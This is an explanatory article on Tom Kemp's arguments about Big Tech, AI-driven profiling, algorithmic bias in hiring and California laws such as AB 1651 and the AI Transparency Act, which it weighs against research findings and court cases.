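# Tom Kemp on artificial intelligence, algorithmic bias and AI accountability

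## Tom Kemp and his argument that AI extends Big Tech's power over data

Tom Kemp is a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who became a privacy campaigner and, since April 2025, has run the agency that enforces California's privacy law. His book *Containing Big Tech* (2023) is about five of the largest technology companies: Meta, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Kemp argues that artificial intelligence (AI) makes the personal data these companies hold more useful to them and more harmful to the people it describes.

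Kemp made his career in computer security as chief executive of Centrify, a firm with more than two thousand business customers. He describes himself as its founder on the website for his book *Containing Big Tech*, but the California Privacy Protection Agency listed him as co-founder when it announced his appointment. He entered politics through the 2020 campaign for Proposition 24, a ballot measure to strengthen California's privacy law. *Tom Kemp*, a profile by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), describes him as a full-time volunteer on the campaign. He led its marketing.

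By his own account in *Introducing the California Delete Act* (Kemp, 2023), Kemp later proposed the Delete Act to State Senator Josh Becker and drafted it with Emory Roane of the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an advocacy group. The law lets Californians send a single deletion request to all registered data brokers, companies that trade in information about people they have never dealt with. As part of his case for the law, Kemp calculated that opting out of five hundred brokers by hand would take 250 hours, at half an hour each. He also proposed and co-drafted SB 942, a 2024 state law on identifying AI-generated content.

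As executive director, Kemp then had to make the deletion system work. It opened in January 2026, and penalties for brokers that ignore it began in August. Smalley (2026), in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*, reports more than 600,000 users and, according to Kemp, an average of over 200 deletions each, which would total at least 120 million. Kemp announced on 24 November 2026 that he was leaving. He starts a new job in January but did not say what it is.

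Kemp had less say over policy than the title of director suggests. A five-member board oversees the agency and picks the director by majority vote, according to the law firm Manatt's *California Privacy Update*. The board also adopts the regulations, so a rule from Kemp's time in office may not be the one he would have written.

### The terms of the debate

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018 gives Californians the right to learn what personal data a business holds on them, to have it deleted and to opt out of its sale. Voters amended the act in 2020 through Proposition 24, which also created the California Privacy Protection Agency, now called CalPrivacy, to write and enforce the act's rules.

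The CCPA defines personal data as information that identifies a person or household, or that a business could reasonably link to one. This includes inferences a business draws to build a profile of someone. If a shop guesses from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant, that guess can be personal data even though she never told anyone. This matters for an argument about AI because much of what AI adds to a database is inference.

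Profiling is the automated processing of such data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their work performance, finances, health, interests, reliability or movements. Automated decision-making goes further, with software wholly or largely deciding matters such as a job application or a loan. California's privacy rules call the technology used for this automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) and set their own test for what qualifies.

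Data brokers merge property records, purchase histories, social media profiles and records of web and app use, then sell the result. Kemp says that brokers also score people, that others use the scores in decisions on loans, housing and jobs, and that the underlying data is wrong half the time. If he is even roughly right about the errors, a person can be refused a flat because of mistakes in a file compiled by a company they have never heard of.

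### From data to AI to market power

Kemp's *Containing Big Tech* opens with a shoot-out in Central California, which he identifies in *Updates and Annotations* (Kemp) as the Mussel Slough Tragedy of 1880, a land dispute between settlers and a railroad. The eight chapters that follow form a connected argument. Chapters 1 to 3 cover the companies' own surveillance, data brokers, and the breaches and identity theft that follow from storing so much data. Chapters 4 to 7 cover what AI does with the data, moving from bias and exploitation to screen addiction, children's safety, and extremism and disinformation. Chapter 8 is about competition.

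Data collection comes first because some of these companies make money from it. In a summary of *Containing Big Tech* for the Next Big Idea Club, a book subscription service, Kemp compares the traces people leave online to car exhaust. Google and Meta gather this "data exhaust" to sell targeted advertising, and he thinks they know more about a user's location, searches and purchases than the user's friends do. The harm he sees at this stage does not depend on AI. Location records can expose someone who has had an abortion in a state that bans it, and any large store of data is a target for theft.

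Kemp's figures on identity theft don't show that Big Tech's data collection had become more dangerous. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, recorded 650,000 cases in 2019 and over 1.4 million in 2021, but a large part of the rise came from criminals claiming government benefits in other people's names during the pandemic.

Kemp argues that Big Tech companies use AI to predict what users will do and then to steer them. A recommendation system estimates how likely a user is to watch, click on or comment on each post or video it could show, and it puts the likeliest items first. Whatever the user does next becomes data for the next estimate. Kemp grants that AI also does useful work, such as letting Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa interpret spoken questions. He objects that Meta tunes its systems to maximise engagement, even though what holds a person's attention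 may not be good for them.

The last link in the chain is dominance. Kemp relies here on network effects, meaning that a service becomes more valuable to each user as others join. A person who leaves Facebook loses touch with the friends who stay, especially if the company keeps its product from working with rival ones. Users therefore accept more data collection than they would in a market with real choice, so dominance leads back to more collection. Kemp puts chapter 8 last for this reason, and argues there that the companies' monopoly positions have worsened the harms described in earlier chapters.

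This account combines two mechanisms, network effects and the data loop, but one can occur without the other. Network effects depend on who else uses a service, while the data loop depends on how much predictions improve with more data. Those gains usually shrink as the data grows, so a company with ten times a rival's data need not be close to ten times as accurate. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, makes a version of the argument that depends less on any single loop. She describes data as both an input to AI and a means by which dominant companies extend their power, and she criticises competition analysis for judging dominance product by product when the companies pool data across many products. On that view, the advantage comes from combining data, because search history, location, email and purchases together support predictions that none of them supports alone.

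The chain also fits some of the five companies better than others. It describes Google and Meta, which depend on advertising, fairly well. But Apple earns most of its money from devices, and Kemp cites its chief executive, Tim Cook, as an early advocate of the idea behind the Delete Act. Kemp writes that "many" of these firms depend on collecting data for advertising, a qualification that the label "Big Tech" tends to obscure.

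### The TikTok test

*Falling Down Rabbit Holes*, an excerpt from Kemp's chapter on children, gives an example of AI steering people (Kemp). In 2021 *Wall Street Journal* reporters set up a few dozen automated TikTok accounts, registered as users aged 13 to 15, to browse the For You feed, TikTok's endless stream of recommended short videos. One account, registered to a 13-year-old, received 569 videos about drug use. Across all the accounts, more than a hundred videos recommended pornography sites, and others encouraged drinking and eating disorders.

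The test's design is good for showing what the system will do. No child had to see the videos, and the reporters knew what age each account had given, so TikTok could not claim it thought the viewer was an adult. The design is much less useful for showing how common the problem was. Kemp doesn't say how many videos the accounts received in total, so readers can't tell what share the 569 made up, and a program that scrolls for hours doesn't behave like a typical teenager. The test also doesn't measure effects on viewers. Kemp uses other material for that, including Meta's internal research on Instagram and teenage girls, and he accepts that the rise in mental health problems among the young has many causes.

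A more awkward difficulty is that TikTok, which is not one of Kemp's five companies, took users from them as a newcomer. He cites mid-2022 figures in which 67 percent of American teenagers used TikTok and 62 percent used Instagram, even though Instagram was years older and owned by Meta. TikTok overcame the network effects that were supposed to keep rivals out by predicting well which videos users would want to see. Its feed draws mostly on strangers' videos, so a new user doesn't need friends on the service.

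This supports the middle step of Kemp's argument but weakens its conclusion. The test is decent evidence that a system built to hold attention will feed harmful material to children. It is not evidence that dominance causes this, because a challenger did it, and competition spread the design when Instagram and YouTube responded with short-video feeds of their own. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI antitrust privacy when more competition makes things worse* raises a similar concern that more competition among the companies that build and supply large AI models could lead to a race to the bottom on privacy.

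Kemp's claim that monopoly worsens the harms is consistent with their also occurring at companies that are not monopolies, and his proposals for children do not depend on a company's size. He would turn off autoplay and notifications by default for children, and would require any online service that children are likely to use to assess and audit its AI systems for harm. He points to Britain's design code for children's services, after which YouTube turned off autoplay for under-18s and TikTok stopped sending late-evening notifications to younger teenagers. Such rules worked on both the incumbent and the challenger, but they govern product design, and breaking up Google would not have produced them.

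### Do recommendation systems polarise their users?

In the Next Big Idea Club summary, Kemp cites critics who say that Meta's recommendations favour controversy and extremism and have left users "measurably more polarized". In the synopsis of chapter 7, he states directly, without citing critics, that Big Tech's use of AI has enabled extremism and disinformation, and that this has exacerbated polarisation. He has also accused the companies of inconsistency, telling SiliconANGLE (2023) that their public policy staffs deny having much influence on people when something bad happens.

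Researchers had already tested the claim on Meta, one of his five companies, and published their first results a few weeks before his book came out. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to move a random group of consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. About 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram took part over three months. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not measurably change, including issue polarisation (distance between people's views on policy) and affective polarisation (dislike of the other party and its supporters). In a companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent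 but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues (2023) cut what users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and again found no measurable effect on attitudes.

These large, careful studies count against the stronger version of Kemp's claim but don't refute it. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer, Lundquist and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Meta's emergency measures around the election had reduced untrustworthy news in the ranked feed, so the comparison was with an algorithm that showed less of it than usual. Three months is also short compared with the years most participants had already spent using ranked feeds. And an experiment on individuals can't detect a change that affects everybody, such as politicians becoming more extreme because extreme posts spread further.

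More recently, Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) changed the content of feeds directly, without help from a platform, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They gave 1,256 users of X a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved these up for some users and down for others. Users who saw fewer such posts grew warmer towards the other party and users who saw more grew colder, in each case by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale. The effect is small for one person, though ten days is not long, and the researchers compared it to about three years of national change.

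Hostile content does move people, then, but the evidence on whether the platform's own ranking does so is less favourable to Kemp. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on shifted opinion in a conservative direction. For example, users became roughly 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise policy issues that Republicans emphasise. It had no significant effect on affective polarisation. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the shift in opinion, apparently because people kept following the activist accounts they had found through it.

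That asymmetry also matters for the Meta results. If a ranked feed changes whom people follow, removing the ranking years later will show little effect, so a null result from switching it off cannot prove that switching it on was harmless. The experiment on X did switch the algorithm on, however, and found persuasion in one direction but no added dislike between the parties. This research supports Kemp's broader point, that these systems can influence people politically without their noticing, better than it supports his specific claim about polarisation. Neither X nor TikTok is one of his five companies.

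## Discrimination in automated decisions and the remedies Kemp proposes

Kemp criticises recommendation systems for steering people, and he worries that software used to screen job applicants, tenants or borrowers may discriminate. He uses the term "digital redlining", after American lenders' old practice of refusing mortgages to whole neighbourhoods, usually Black ones. A model that scores loan applicants can produce much the same pattern even if nobody at the lender intends it.

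### How bias gets in

In his summary of the book, Kemp writes that bias can "seep into AI" and lead to unfair outcomes for certain groups. In *Hitting the Books*, a book excerpt on AI regulation published by the technology site Engadget, he quotes two researchers on the causes. Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, says that a more diverse data set would not be enough to fix the problem. Olga Russakovsky, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects AI systems to become less biased as the people who build them become more diverse.

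The field's standard account, as given in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, is more detailed and traces algorithmic bias to every stage of a system's development and use, from the framing of the problem through the training data to deployment. The training data is the best-known source. A hiring model learns from past applications labelled with their outcomes. If managers preferred men, the label "hired" partly reflects that preference, and the model learns to reproduce it. The model also has less data on groups with few past applicants, so its predictions for them will tend to be less accurate.

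Deleting race or sex from the data doesn't solve this, because other facts act as proxies. A postcode can stand in for race, and a gap in employment can stand in for having had a child. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes AI as finding patterns in large amounts of data and using them to make predictions. A model will use a proxy if it helps predict the label. Kemp's argument about data collection matters here too, because the more a company knows about someone, the harder it is to keep their race or sex out of a prediction.

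The choice of what to predict can do as much damage. An employer wants good workers but can't measure "good" directly, so it might train a model to predict how long each applicant would stay. If women leave that company sooner because it treats mothers badly, the model will score women lower because of the company's own failing. A representative data set would not correct this, which fits Gebru's remark. Kemp's call for more diverse design teams is harder to assess. A diverse team may notice a poor choice of what to predict sooner, but the company still has to measure how its tool affects each group.

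### What Kemp would require

Gebru suggested something like the Food and Drug Administration for algorithms, and Kemp would give that role to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). "Big Tech and others" would send the FTC an impact assessment for each AI system in a high-impact area such as housing, employment or credit. He takes the idea from two federal bills, the Algorithmic Accountability Act and the American Data Privacy and Protection Act.

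The comparison with the FDA makes the proposal sound stronger than it is. The FDA can keep a drug off the market until the maker shows that it is safe and effective, whereas Kemp would require companies to file a document. He does not say in his road map whether the FTC could block a system, or what would happen to a company that filed a poor assessment or none.

The two bills also differ on who checks companies' assessments and who can see them. Under the Algorithmic Accountability Act, the FTC would host a public repository and get 75 more staff to enforce the law, according to IAPP's *US lawmakers propose Algorithmic Accountability Act*. The ADPPA let companies carry out their own assessments without requiring an independent audit, a weakness that thenexus.today's *Automated Systems and Discrimination* pointed out at the time.

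Congress has passed neither the ADPPA nor the Algorithmic Accountability Act. A House committee approved the ADPPA by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, but the bill went no further (Mayer Brown, 2022). Representative Yvette Clarke reintroduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in September 2025, and congress.wiki (2025) lists no progress since. Kemp used the ADPPA as a model selectively. In August 2022, he wrote on his blog about Californian opposition to the bill as a "trap", because it would have overridden state law.

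Kemp wants individuals to have a right to know about automated decisions and a right to object to them. He bases the right to know on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document that the White House science office published in 2022. The blueprint says people should know when an automated system is in use and understand how and why it contributes to outcomes that affect them. Kemp suggests that the FTC could turn this into a rule if either bill passed. He compares the right to object to the control people should have over their personal data, so it would work much like an opt-out. But he doesn't say what a company must do when someone objects. An employer might have to let a person review the job application, or it might be free to drop the application.

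The strongest sanction in Kemp's plan is a private right of action, which would let people sue over harm from an AI system without waiting for a regulator. It depends on the other remedies, because people are unlikely to sue if they don't know that software rejected them.

Kemp also proposes that accredited professionals certify AI systems, as certified public accountants do for financial statements. He points to a standard that the International Organization for Standardization was developing and to the risk framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology released in January 2023. However, people who test AI have not agreed on what counts as fair in the way that accountants have agreed on what counts as revenue, so a certificate could mean quite different things depending on the test used.

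### The California workplace bill

AB 1651, the Workplace Technology Accountability Act, contains many of the details that Kemp's road map leaves out. The 2022 California bill covered electronic monitoring of workers and software that makes or assists decisions about hiring, pay, scheduling, discipline or dismissal. Kemp posted an overview of it in June 2022 and co-wrote a longer analysis, *Overview and commentary of the California Workplace Technology Accountability Act* (Hilliard, Kazim and colleagues, 2022), which calls the bill a step in the right direction. Kemp's three co-authors all worked at Holistic AI, a London company that sells AI assessments, so they had a commercial interest in a law requiring such assessments.

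Under the bill, an employer had to tell workers about a decision system within a reasonable time before introducing it. The notice had to describe the decisions, the data, the system's output, and who had built the system and would run it. The state's Labor Agency would get a copy within ten days. Employers could not hire, discipline or fire someone based on the system's output alone. They could rely on the output only if a reviewer with enough authority, time and expertise corroborated it with other evidence.

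The bill was much stricter than the ADPPA on impact assessments. An independent assessor had to examine the system before the employer used it, separately for each type of position. The report had to cover:

- the system's inputs, outputs, design and training
- why an algorithm was better than a non-automated method
- the risk of false positives and false negatives
- possible harm to workers' legal rights, privacy and finances, and the steps taken to reduce it

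Workers could comment anonymously on a preliminary version. The final report went to the Labor Agency, and if the report found bias, it also went to the state's workplace discrimination agency. Breaking the assessment rules carried a fine of $20,000 per violation, and breaking the rules on algorithms carried one of $2,500 to $20,000. An employer shared liability if its software vendor failed to comply.

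Hilliard and colleagues found several practical problems with the bill. The Labor Agency might receive hundreds of thousands of reports a year and be unable to read them, so some employers could expect to get away with sending nothing. They suggested a dedicated review team, and relief for small businesses, which would have faced the same assessment costs as large ones. The bill also gave workers notice without a clear right to refuse, so a worker who objected to monitoring might lose the job. In this respect it fell well short of the right to object that Kemp set out in his book a year later.

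The bill had stalled by the time Kemp wrote about it. It passed its first committee by 5 votes to 2, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1651* (2022), and then died in the Assembly's privacy committee. The Office of Assemblymember Ash Kalra (2022), who wrote the bill, announced on 26 April that the issue needed more time. CalChamber (2022), the state's chamber of commerce, had lobbied against the bill, calling its mandates "overbroad" and "unworkable" and warning that the penalties could wipe out small businesses over a good-faith mistake. The article Kemp co-wrote, published in August, still discusses how the bill might change as it moves forward.

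California legislators passed a narrower successor, SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses" Act, in 2025, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), one of his reasons was that forthcoming rules from the state privacy agency, which Kemp was running by then, already covered some of the same issues.

### A worked example

Suppose a hiring tool screens 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and passes 50 from A and 30 from B. (This example is not Kemp's.) The ratio of B's pass rate to A's is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. The 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. Group B would have needed 40 passes to reach that threshold.

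The guideline is a warning sign and doesn't settle whether the employer broke the law. Employers can defend a test that measures something the job requires. Group size also matters. If the tool treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. With only ten applicants per group, 5 passing from one and 3 from the other would give the same ratio of 0.6, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

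A rejected applicant from group B would learn from a notice that software had scored her, and perhaps which data it used, but not what happened to the other 199 people. She could not work out the 0.6 from her own rejection, so she might not know she had anything to complain about.

An assessment could reveal the 0.6 ratio if the employer knows each applicant's group. It could also look for the cause. Suppose the tool deducts points for employment gaps. If removing that deduction raises group B's passes to 42 while group A's stay at 50, the ratio rises to 0.84, above the guideline.

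A good assessor would look at mistakes as well as pass rates. If 60 people in each group could do the job and everyone the tool passed was among them, the tool rejected 10 capable people from group A and 30 from group B. But if only 50 people in A and 30 in B could do the job, the same ratio of 0.6 might involve no mistakes. Because the same pass rates can come with different mistakes, the AB 1651 requirement to report false positives and false negatives was useful, and two honest assessors can disagree about whether a tool is fair.

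An opt-out can leave most of the disparity in place. If ten people from group B opt out and human reviewers pass five of them, while the tool passes 27 of the remaining 90, the group has 32 passes. The overall ratio improves from 0.6 to 0.64, but the tool still passes 30 percent of the group B members it assesses. The people who most need to opt out may not know it unless the employer shows them the assessment.

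### The Workday case and New York's audit law

The discrimination claims in *Mobley v. Workday*, an ongoing federal case in California, test Kemp's diagnosis. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Hale (2026) reported in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* that the plaintiff alleges the company's screening tools blocked him from over 100 jobs before employers had considered him. Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that the judge refused in June 2026 to dismiss claims against the company.

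The parties now disagree over whether applicants can sue together. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval to a collective action on age discrimination, and more than 15,000 people have joined. The plaintiffs also want nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from 10 November in which Workday opposed those classes and asked the judge to break up the age collective. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

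Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It offers this as a reason to break up the group, but the lack of evidence is also a decent argument for the right to know that Kemp proposes. If each employer had told applicants when it used such a feature, the two sides would not still be arguing about it more than three years into the case. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained contains no ages. An assessment that tested pass rates by age would have had to deal with the missing ages before anyone used the tool.

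Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' declarations report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the inference that the software caused any particular rejection, but doesn't rule it out, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, and the declarations give no pass rates to compare. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated, and the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

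The case also shows that Kemp's private right of action leaves open whom an applicant should sue. Workday says that it is a vendor that made none of the decisions, and that its customers configure the features and choose whom to reject. An employer could in turn blame the software. AB 1651 would have made employers jointly liable for a vendor's failures. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reported that a Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

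New York City's Local Law 144 already requires employers to commission a bias audit of automated hiring tools and notify candidates ten working days before using one. Mills reports that the penalty is up to $1,500 per violation per day, but that a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement. Hilliard and colleagues feared the same enforcement failure in California, where an agency might have had the power to act but not the capacity. *Algorithmic Bias and Accountability*, a law review article, treats the New York ordinance as a starting point and recommends that organisations assess a tool's ethical risks before assessing its bias.

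The lawsuit and the comptroller's audit show that outsiders struggle to find out how often hiring tools discriminate, but neither measures the rate itself. They therefore support Kemp's case for disclosure more than they support any claim about how common the harm is. The difficulty is not limited to Big Tech, since Workday is not one of Kemp's five companies and any employer that buys a screening tool can create it.

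### The comparison with human judgement

Business groups often argue that automated tools can reduce human bias, which applies to Kemp's argument even if they were not necessarily answering him. Recruiters have prejudices and bad days, and an auditor can't rerun their decisions with one detail changed, as they can by putting the same application through a model a thousand times with a different name on it. Orly Lobel, a law professor, says in McKinsey's *Author Talks* that technology can do harm but could also be designed as an "equality machine".

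The journalist Hilke Schellmann, who investigated hiring software for a book, told New Lines Magazine that the software was supposed to test everyone in the same way, but that she found a lot of bias in some of the tools. Consistency can also make matters worse, because applicants rejected by a prejudiced manager can try another company, but a flaw in a popular tool can count against them at each employer that uses it.

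Whether a tool is fairer than recruiters therefore depends on the tool and the people it replaces. If recruiters had passed 50 applicants from group A and only 20 from group B, the ratio would have been 0.4, and a tool with a ratio of 0.6 would be an improvement but still fall short of the guideline. AB 1651 would have made employers produce some of this evidence by explaining why the algorithm was superior. The objection is a good reason to require assessments, but it weakens the case for opt-outs, because a person who opts out of a biased tool may be assessed by a more biased recruiter.

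### Half measures

Other critics think remedies like Kemp's do too little. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog and co-authors, who were not necessarily writing about Kemp either, have called transparency and bias mitigation "half measures". Companies can disclose a harmful practice and continue it, and a system that treats every group equally can still subject all of them to intrusive monitoring. A related criticism, made in an essay from the London School of Economics, is that the focus on bias neglects the power of the companies that own the computing infrastructure.

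In *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*, Zalnieriute blames the failure to control abuses of AI on an overemphasis on procedural safeguards. One of her examples is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used averaged income figures to demand welfare repayments from people who often owed nothing. A clear notice about the averaging might have helped some of them contest the demand, but the method would still have been unlawful, and the remedy was to stop using it.

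Kemp's road map addresses one of the LSE essay's concerns, the concentration of power, with measures that go beyond disclosure. It includes lawsuits by people whom AI has harmed and closer scrutiny of Big Tech's purchases of AI companies. Kemp also suggests that the government consider making companies open up their AI intellectual property, as a 1956 settlement made the Bell telephone company license its patents to other businesses without royalties.

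But they don't tell a company which uses of AI are off limits, so the objection is valid on this point. AB 1651 went further by banning facial recognition, emotion recognition and predictions about a worker's personality in employment decisions, however accurate an assessment found them to be. Hilliard and colleagues objected only to a related ban on feeding customer ratings into the software, which they thought impractical for jobs that involve serving the public. Kemp had therefore co-authored an analysis of a bill with outright prohibitions, but his road map for AI a year later proposed none.

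## The California AI Transparency Act: labels and detection tools for AI-generated content

SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, applies to companies that offer generative AI, meaning software that produces new images, video, audio or text. They must mark some of what their systems produce and give the public a way to check for the marks. The act does not address bias. It does not help a job applicant whom software has rejected, and a company whose image generator draws every surgeon as a man can still comply.

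Kemp (2025) writes in *State of Washington Looks to Make AI More Transparent* that he also testified a few times for the bill he had helped draft. Senator Josh Becker carried the bill, as he had the Delete Act.

### How the bill changed in 2024

Kemp presented the bill on his blog on 17 January 2024, the day Becker introduced it. That version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024), only stated an intention to help consumers tell whether images, audio, video or text came from generative AI. In Palo Alto Online's *Real or fake?* (2024), Becker said he was worried about political misinformation and deepfakes, which realistically show people saying or doing things they never did.

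By March the bill would have required providers to put an unavoidable visible label on images, text and video, and to register with the state's technology department, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024). A coalition of industry groups opposed the bill. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, but later amendments let users choose whether to include the visible label and dropped the requirement to label text.

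Alan Kyle, a technology policy specialist, had objected to both of those provisions. At a hearing on 2 July, Kemp said an unnamed critic had written that the changes "fixed the biggest issues" with the bill. In Techdirt's *California AI Bill Tells GenAI Startups To Nerd Harder*, Kyle replied that the words seemed to come from Kyle's own LinkedIn post, and that the bill was still fundamentally flawed because it forced companies to build detection tools. Kemp had quoted the post almost word for word, but he made the critic sound more satisfied with the bill than Kyle was.

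The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August with 73 votes in favour, according to FastDemocracy's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), and Governor Newsom signed it on 19 September. The Office of Senator Josh Becker's *Governor Signs Landmark AI Transparency Bill, Empowering Consumers to Identify AI-Generated Content* reported that the bill had no opposition by then. Kemp later used the lack of opposition as an argument for a similar bill when he testified in Washington State. The companies probably stopped objecting partly because the bill now required less of them.

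### Kemp's reasons

In that January 2025 testimony in Washington, Kemp argued that people should be able to know whether what they see online is real, quoting Senator Brian Schatz, who had co-sponsored a bipartisan federal bill on AI labelling. He said the largest companies had already promised to build tools for this, and European law would require comparable labelling anyway. He added that the Washington bill prescribed no particular technology and would not stifle start-ups, because it covered only providers with over a million users.

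In the summer of 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, voluntarily promised the White House that they would develop watermarking. Kemp told the Washington state committee that the bill "codifies that pledge", according to the Transparency Coalition's *Two AI transparency bills get first hearing in Washington legislature* (2025). The coalition, an advocacy group that backed both bills, added that OpenAI had failed to develop or release the promised mechanisms.

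That was too harsh, because at least one company had partly kept its word without a law. The Transparency Coalition's *Gov. Newsom signs California AI Transparency Act into law* (2024) reports that the coalition's founder, Jai Jaisimha, had told California legislators that OpenAI was already using an industry standard to mark images from its DALL-E model. This doesn't defeat Kemp's argument, since a company can drop a voluntary practice at any time, and a mark is much more useful if every provider applies one.

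### Two rounds of amendment

The act was due to start on 1 January 2026. Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) explains that AB 853, which Newsom signed in October 2025, moved the date to 2 August 2026. The bill also added duties for large online platforms from January 2027. The first duties took effect in August 2026 as planned, but SB 1000, also by Becker, then rewrote them. It became law on 30 September 2026 and applied immediately.

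The table compares the strict draft of March 2024 with the act Newsom signed and the act in force now.

| | Draft of March 2024 | Signed September 2024 | Since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers covered | Over 1 million monthly users | Over 1 million monthly users | Any size, if the public in California can use the system |
| AI-generated text | Covered in part | Not covered | Not covered |
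| Visible ("manifest") label | Compulsory | Provider must offer it, user decides | No requirement |
| Hidden ("latent") disclosure | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory, with added details |
| Free public checking tool | Provider's own | Provider's own | Provider's own or a suitable third party's |
| Licensee disables the marking | Provider ends access | Provider revokes the licence within 96 hours | Provider ends the licence or sends a formal notice within 72 hours |
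| Who can sue | Attorney General | Attorney General, city attorneys, county counsel | Attorney General, city attorneys, county counsel |

Kemp had argued that the million-user threshold protected start-ups, but SB 1000 removed it, so a two-person company with a public image generator now has the same basic duties as Google. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that the law also narrowed an exemption for entertainment to video games without user-made content. Small providers can, however, send users to someone else's checking tool instead of building their own.

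The visible label was required for less than two months. Becker justified ending the requirement by arguing, in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), that visible labels lead people to treat unlabelled content as authentic and labelled content as suspect. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), which supported the original act, objected that a visible label is still the easiest way for consumers to see where content came from.

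CITED is right about convenience, but the old rule did little to prevent deception, because users chose whether to add the label and someone making a fake would leave it off. Becker's worry about unlabelled content also applies to hidden marks, because a viewer who checks an image and finds none may wrongly conclude that it is real.

### Following one image

Suppose that in December 2026 someone uses an image generator to make a picture of a flooded polling station, hoping to keep voters at home. (The example is invented.) As it creates the file, the provider's system must embed a hidden disclosure, to the extent that this is technically feasible. The enacted text of SB 1000, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, requires the disclosure to contain, directly or through a permanent web link:

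- the provider's name
- the name and version of the AI system
- the time and date
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created the content or altered it

The two main places to put the disclosure are the file's metadata and an invisible watermark. Metadata is information stored in the file alongside the picture, such as the time a photograph was taken. An invisible watermark is a pattern in the pixels that is too faint to see but regular enough for software to find. The act lets the provider choose between them, but the disclosure must now work with widely recognised industry standards and be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult" to remove.

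The user posts the picture of the flood on a social network. A suspicious viewer can upload it, or paste a link to it, into the provider's free tool. If the mark has survived, the tool shows which system made the picture and when. It will not identify the user unless the user has expressly agreed.

If the tool finds nothing, the viewer learns little, because the photograph could be genuine, another company's generator could have made it, or someone could have removed the mark.

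### Why Kemp stressed programming interfaces

Each provider's detection tool has to identify only content from its own system, and a viewer rarely knows which system made a piece of content. Kyle wondered whether people would have to visit 5, 15 or 50 websites to check one picture. The number could be even higher now that the user threshold is gone.

Kemp's answer is the act's requirement that every detection tool support an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests. A news site or browser extension could use these APIs to send the polling station picture to every provider at once and show the viewer one combined answer. Kemp praised the requirement when Newsom signed the act, and predicted that it would "create an ecosystem of tools and technology" for consumers.

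It is a sensible answer to Kyle's complaint, but someone must build the combined service and keep it connected to all the providers. SB 1000 may help more than the API rule did, because common standards would let a single tool read many companies' marks. Open access also lets a forger change an image slightly, query the tool and repeat until it no longer finds the mark. The act now lets providers put reasonable limits on access to prevent misuse, but limits that are too tight will also shut out the independent developers Kemp had in mind.

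### Lost marks and false ones

According to the Assembly committee's 2026 analysis, watermarking is "in its infancy", and common screenshot tools, file compression and image editors can strip watermarks relatively easily. The analysis gives no figures for how often this happens and doesn't distinguish between marking methods. A screenshot loses the metadata because it copies only what is on the screen, but a watermark in the pixels has a better chance of surviving. Still, Becker himself told the committee that some marking methods could not yet withstand compression, added noise or deliberate attack.

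This fits poorly with what supporters had said earlier. Jaisimha testified in 2024 that the technology was "proven", and Kemp told Washington legislators that recent advances, such as Google's SynthID watermark, made the requirements technically possible. By 2026 the Transparency Coalition wrote that provenance technology, which records where content came from, was still in development. Kemp's claim was more modest and holds up better, since a company can certainly embed a mark, though the mark may be gone by the time a stranger sees the picture.

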